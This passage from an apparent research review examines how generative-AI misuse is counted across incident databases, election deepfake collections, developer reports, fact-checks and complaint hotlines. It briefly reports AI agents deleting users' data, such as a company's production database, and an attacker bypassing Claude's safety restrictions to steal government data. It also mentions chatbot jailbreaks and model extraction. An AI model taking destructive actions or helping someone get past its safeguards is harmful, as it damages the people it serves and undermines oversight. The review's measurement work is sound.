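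Cases are the easiest of these units to count, but it isn't always clear where one case ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem. The database has one entry for a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and another for Russia's wider use of AI in campaigns to erode Western support for Ukraine. The second entry covers a long-running operation with many separate acts, but journalists often merge such acts into one story, so editors lack the details they would need to split the entry.

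Estimating the number of victims from the entries is very imprecise. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many people lost money in the deepfake investment scams recorded in that database. For the 21 matching entries from 2025, the estimate ranged from 23 people to 970,166.

### Is most misuse technically simple?

Marchal and colleagues conclude that most cases involved easily accessible tools that required little expertise, rather than sophisticated attacks on AI systems. The sample supports this conclusion for reported misuse. At least 84% of the cases involved only exploitation, and typical examples, such as cloned voices and "undressing" services, relied on tools that anyone could use. The support is somewhat indirect because the coders recorded what each actor did, not how much skill it took. A crude fake photograph and a well-planned fraud using a fake video conference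 both count as exploitation.

The claim is much weaker for misuse in general. The only two attacks outside research, Nightshade and FreedomGPT, are tools their makers released openly, so the sample appears to contain no covert attacks. How strongly this suggests that covert attacks are rare depends on how often they reach the news. If *N* covert attacks took place and each independently had a probability *r* of entering the dataset, the probability of finding none is (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

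| Chance that an attack enters the dataset | Probability of finding none if there were 20 attacks | Probability of finding none if there were 200 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 36% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 82% |

If one attack in 20 became a case, finding none would practically rule out 200 attacks. If only one in 1,000 did, finding none would be likely with either 20 attacks or 200, so it would barely help to distinguish between them. Nobody knows the true figure, but companies' reluctance to disclose attacks suggests that it is low. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions in a private conversation also has no reason to tell a journalist. Marchal and colleagues warn that the real number of attacks may be higher than two.

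### Why report counts rise and fall

Comparing one year's reports with the next brings in another complication, the growth in the use of AI. Mengesha and colleagues separate a raw count into three factors, which amount to:

number of reports = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is reported

The number of misuse cases in media reports can double because people use AI more, because each use has become more harmful, or because journalists have become more interested in misuse.

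The factors are easiest to separate where the law requires reports. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in the United States, whose operators must report certain crashes. Recorded incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but they estimate that the distance driven grew faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Incidents per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

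The chance that the media will report a given case of generative AI misuse is unknown and probably changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, combined incidents from news reports, lawsuits and company disclosures into an index for 2023 to 2025. The index grew by about 100% a year, while a similar index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period.

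This may mean that AI became safer to use, but Trout and colleagues point to two opposing biases. Public attention to AI leads to more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. They suspect the second effect is much stronger. If the average incident became five times less likely to be recorded over those two years, harm per use did not fall.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that comparisons over time are safer than absolute counts if the bias stays constant, because it then cancels out. But the novelty of deepfakes has probably changed. Deliberate misuse also lacks a good equivalent of miles driven, because the relevant figure would be the number of attempts, including failures, which attackers don't publish. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to deepfake investment scams, they judged that both the harm and people's exposure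 had probably grown between 2024 and 2025, but they could not establish which had grown faster.

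## What other records of misuse show

Marchal and colleagues gathered their cases from the news and social media. Other researchers and organisations have used incident databases, collections of election deepfakes, AI companies' investigations of their own users, fact-checks and complaints from the public. Agreement between two of these sources is stronger evidence if their cases were collected independently.

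### Incident databases

Li and colleagues studied the 499 entries in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository in which a generative AI system was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software selects its entries, whereas people submit and review entries in the other two. They coded every failure that contributed to each incident. Malicious use was the most common, with 198 incidents (40%), ahead of problematic data collection (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) and hallucination (56), in which a model presents false information as fact.

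Much of the malicious use was impersonation. The most common type of harm was to people's autonomy, and when malicious use caused it, someone had usually posed as another person. Several companies, for example, lost money to fake versions of their executives. Most of the malicious incidents that caused political, psychological or financial harm also used deepfakes. This fits the prominence of Impersonation in the 2024 study, but the percentages are not comparable because Li and colleagues used different categories.

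Text was the main output in 219 of the 499 incidents (44%), followed by images (93), video (76), mixed outputs (62) and audio (49), whereas images narrowly led text in the 2024 study. The studies probably differ because Li and colleagues included malfunctions. Hallucination was a prevalent failure in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most prevalent failure for every other kind of output. A lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations without checking them adds to the text total, even with no intent to deceive.

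Including malfunctions also lowers the share of malicious use, and including older kinds of AI lowers it further. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving a wide range of AI systems, which found that most harms were not malicious. The share of misuse also depends on how it is defined. Li and colleagues counted "undisclosed or unwelcome use", such as students cheating or companies replacing human artists, separately from malicious use. Some of this use was deliberate and potentially harmful, so it could meet the broader definition of misuse that Marchal and colleagues used. If all 80 of these incidents did, misuse would account for 56% of the 499 incidents instead of 40%.

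The OECD's monitor works on a larger scale. It relies on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, cyberattacks, child safety, privacy and health. Some themes' share of coverage grew over time, others' shrank, and some themes drew attention only intermittently.

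A theme's share of coverage can fall while the number of reports about it rises. If deepfakes made up 30 of 100 reports in one year and 60 of 300 in the next, the number would double but the share would drop from 30% to 20%. The themes are also much broader than the tactics. "Synthetic media" could include Impersonation, Falsification and NCII, so its share of coverage can't show whether the ranking of those tactics is right.

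The AI Incident Database is a closer comparison. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported that the database's entries on malicious actors had increased eightfold since 2022, more than any other type. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video had outnumbered those linked to autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The eightfold figure comes from a tool that sorts the entries with a language model and that its makers had not yet fully validated. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflected greater media scrutiny of AI.

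Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 entries that the database added from February to April 2026:

| Type of harm | New entries |
|---|---|
| Synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud | 22 |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 |
| Misuse of privacy, identity or likeness | 12 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and harassment | 11 |
| False material in courts, policy and journalism | 10 |
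| Chatbot and companion risks | 9 |
| Failures of AI agents and workflow software | 7 |
| Cybersecurity and adversarial use | 5 |
| All others | 17 |

The scams mostly fit the 2024 study's description of impersonation for fraud. Typical examples are fake videos in which doctors and celebrities appear to recommend investments or miracle cures. Some of the political entries also fit the study's account of misuse. In Bulgaria, a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles with generated photographs amplified a party's posts before an election. Marchal and colleagues would presumably have coded this as both "Sockpuppeting" and "Scaling and Amplification".

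Scams have a clear lead partly because of where Atherton looked. Many of the new entries describe older events, and Atherton had been searching news sources in the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. At least nine of the 22 scams come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without them, scams would not clearly outnumber the political entries.

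AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, are a more recent addition. In most of the seven failures, an agent damaged its user's work, for instance by deleting a company's production database. Marchal and colleagues would have excluded these as accidents. The five cybersecurity entries are misuse. In one, an attacker reportedly bypassed Claude's safety restrictions to help steal Mexican government data.

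Two studies of narrower subjects also drew on these databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* found a sharp rise in malicious use among incidents involving children, especially from 2023 to 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, which were covered in 1,114 media reports. Since no authority measures how much people use deepfake tools, the researchers estimated it from the popularity of eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. This estimate is rough because many people make deepfakes with commercial apps and never visit GitHub.

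These sources all rely mainly on the news, so their agreement with the 2024 study does not independently confirm that impersonation is the most common form of misuse. Li and colleagues warn that deepfake impersonation may be over-reported. The agreement somewhat supports the study's coding, though, because other people using different categories also found impersonation prominent in similar material.

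### Election deepfakes

The technology magazine WIRED collected 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, AI researchers at Princeton University, reviewed them all in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases, including parodies, wrong answers from chatbots, and campaign material such as a speech translated into a language the candidate didn't speak. In one of these, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of their own voice to talk to voters.

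This finding is compatible with the 2024 study, in which influencing opinion was the goal coded most often. Marchal and colleagues would have excluded the chatbots' mistakes, but their definition of misuse does not require deception, so their 66 codings for influencing opinion are not a count of disinformation.

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. A voice actor, for example, could have recorded the robocall that imitated President Biden. They cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes" (misleading media made without AI) were seven times as common as AI-generated content in its collection of misinformation about the 2024 US election.

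The price of a single item understates what AI changes for people who need many. At $200 each, 5,000 different fake profiles would cost $1 million, more than most spammers could justify. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that political misinformation is limited by distribution rather than production, because additional fakes compete for the same attention and mostly reach people who already agree with them. That argument is reasonable for persuasion but doesn't apply to fraud, where a single convincing call can be enough. They accept this difference and treat the four financial scams in WIRED's collection as a separate problem.

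*Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, by the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, covers a larger collection of 133 election deepfakes in 30 countries. Of these, 69% included generated audio, 55% video and 20% images. The percentages add up to more than 100 because 44% combined different media, mainly audio and video.

Audio and video were also prominent in the 2024 study's Impersonation cases, where they accounted for 49 of the 56 links between the tactic and a kind of output. The frequent combination of audio and video in the GMF collection supports the suspicion that the study's coders did not record the fake voices in many fake videos. The GMF collection contains only deepfakes, which excludes text such as an AI-written article about an invented scandal, so it cannot show how common text was.

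### AI developers' own records

AI companies can examine how people use their models, so they can find misuse that never reaches the news. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, attempts to sway opinion, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The actors included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals.

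This list looks quite different from the 2024 study's, in which Marchal and colleagues coded cyberattacks as a goal only three times and surveillance not at all. In one of Anthropic's cases, a group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies. In another, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic reported that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it described, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

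Other records also differ greatly from the study on model extraction, which the study coded only once or twice. In February 2026, Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* described frequent extraction attacks by private companies around the world, but gave no count. Google had not observed direct attacks on leading models by advanced persistent threat groups, which are typically state-backed hackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models.

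Part of this difference may come from definitions. Distillation can copy much of what a model does without revealing its inner details, so a coder using a strict definition might not have counted it as model extraction.

Their taxonomy also has no obvious tactic for using a chatbot to break into a company's computers. Such an attack does not compromise the AI system itself, and none of the exploitation tactics describes writing malicious code. The coders could record a cyberattack as the goal, but they would have had to choose Scaling and Amplification, Model diversion or another tactic meant for other things.

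Anthropic's cases complicate the study's contrast between simple misuse and sophisticated attacks. The company concluded that individuals could use AI to run campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. If so, an attacker with little skill and a widely available tool can carry out a technically complex attack.

None of this shows that cyber operations are more common than impersonation. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse, so counting them would not show how common each tactic is. Each company also knows mainly about misuse of its own products. Claude is mostly used for text and code, and people who want to clone a voice or make a fake nude image usually use other tools. Developers also have commercial motives, since accusing a competitor of copying may help them in court or with governments.

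Incident databases also draw on developers' disclosures. One of the five cybersecurity entries in Atherton's round-up records Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled Claude through fraudulent accounts. Such an event is one piece of evidence, even when both a company and a database list it.

### Fact-checks and official complaints

Fact-checkers look for false claims that have reached a wide audience. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, which the charity Full Fact produced with the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered content from January 2025 to March 2026. People across the UK had seen them tens of millions of times. Full Fact judged 94 (84%) to be substantively false or misleading, but 46 (41%) to have substantive potential for specific harm, such as financial loss, damage to health or social unrest.

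Differences in what was counted help explain why the 84% figure seems to conflict with Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that half of election uses were not deceptive. They reviewed all known uses of AI in elections, including open and legitimate ones, while Full Fact began with content that was inaccurate in some way. Full Fact also included false statements from chatbots, which the 2024 study left out.

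Full Fact identified 39 potential outcomes that could affect much or all of society, and only eight that could affect individuals at random, for example through scams or false health advice. Scams therefore look far less prominent than in Atherton's round-up. This is weak evidence of how common scams are, because fact-checkers concentrate on public claims and fraudsters often work through private calls and messages.

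Complaints are a better source on fraud, although victims must first realise that someone has deceived them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) included a section on complaints that mention AI in its annual report for the first time in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Victims who don't recognise a cloned voice have no reason to mention AI, so the section can miss their cases. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that investment scams caused most of the AI-related losses and that the FBI acknowledged its figures may be too low.

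In 2025, IC3 recorded losses of $8.6 billion from investment fraud, $3 billion from business email compromise and $797.9 million from impersonation of government officials, whether or not the crimes involved AI. In business email compromise, criminals often pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, much as the fraudsters did in the Hong Kong video call. These totals show that impersonation was already lucrative, but they don't show how much of it now involves AI.

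The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual exploitation from the public and online companies. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. The 2023 figure is about 25 times the total number of cases in the 2024 study, which has only nine codings for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

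In 2025, about 7,000 of these reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, and 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and text prompts, together less than a tenth of the total. Another 145,000 involved using AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file, and 12,000 came from companies that had found such material in training data, which is not misuse in the study's sense. More than 200,000 lacked enough information to show how AI was involved, up from 133,000 in NCMEC's earlier version of the same breakdown.

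The NCMEC figures show that media reports captured a tiny fraction of AI-related child exploitation. They do not prove that CSAM was more common than Impersonation. No equivalent hotline collects reports of cloned voices and fake executives, and the news may have missed just as large a share of those cases.

| Source | Unit counted | Leading misuse | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Incident in two databases | Malicious use, much of it impersonation | Gradual or concealed harm |
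| OECD | News event | Not comparable: 14 broad themes | Anything the news does not cover |
| Atherton | New database entry | Deepfake scams (22 of 109) | Places and languages that editors have not searched |
| Knight First Amendment Institute | Known use of AI in an election | Deceptive political content (39 of 78) | Misuse outside politics |
| GMF | Election deepfake | Fake audio (69%) | Text |
| Anthropic | Selected operation | No ranking, but many cyber operations | Ordinary misuse and other companies' tools |
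| Google | Selected observation | Model extraction | Ordinary misuse and other companies' tools |
| Full Fact | Piece of false content | False claims with effects on society | Private fraud and abuse |
| IC3 | Complaint and reported loss | Investment fraud, with or without AI | AI that victims do not recognise |
| NCMEC | Report of child exploitation | AI use on existing abuse files, where the use is known | Undetected material and all other misuse |
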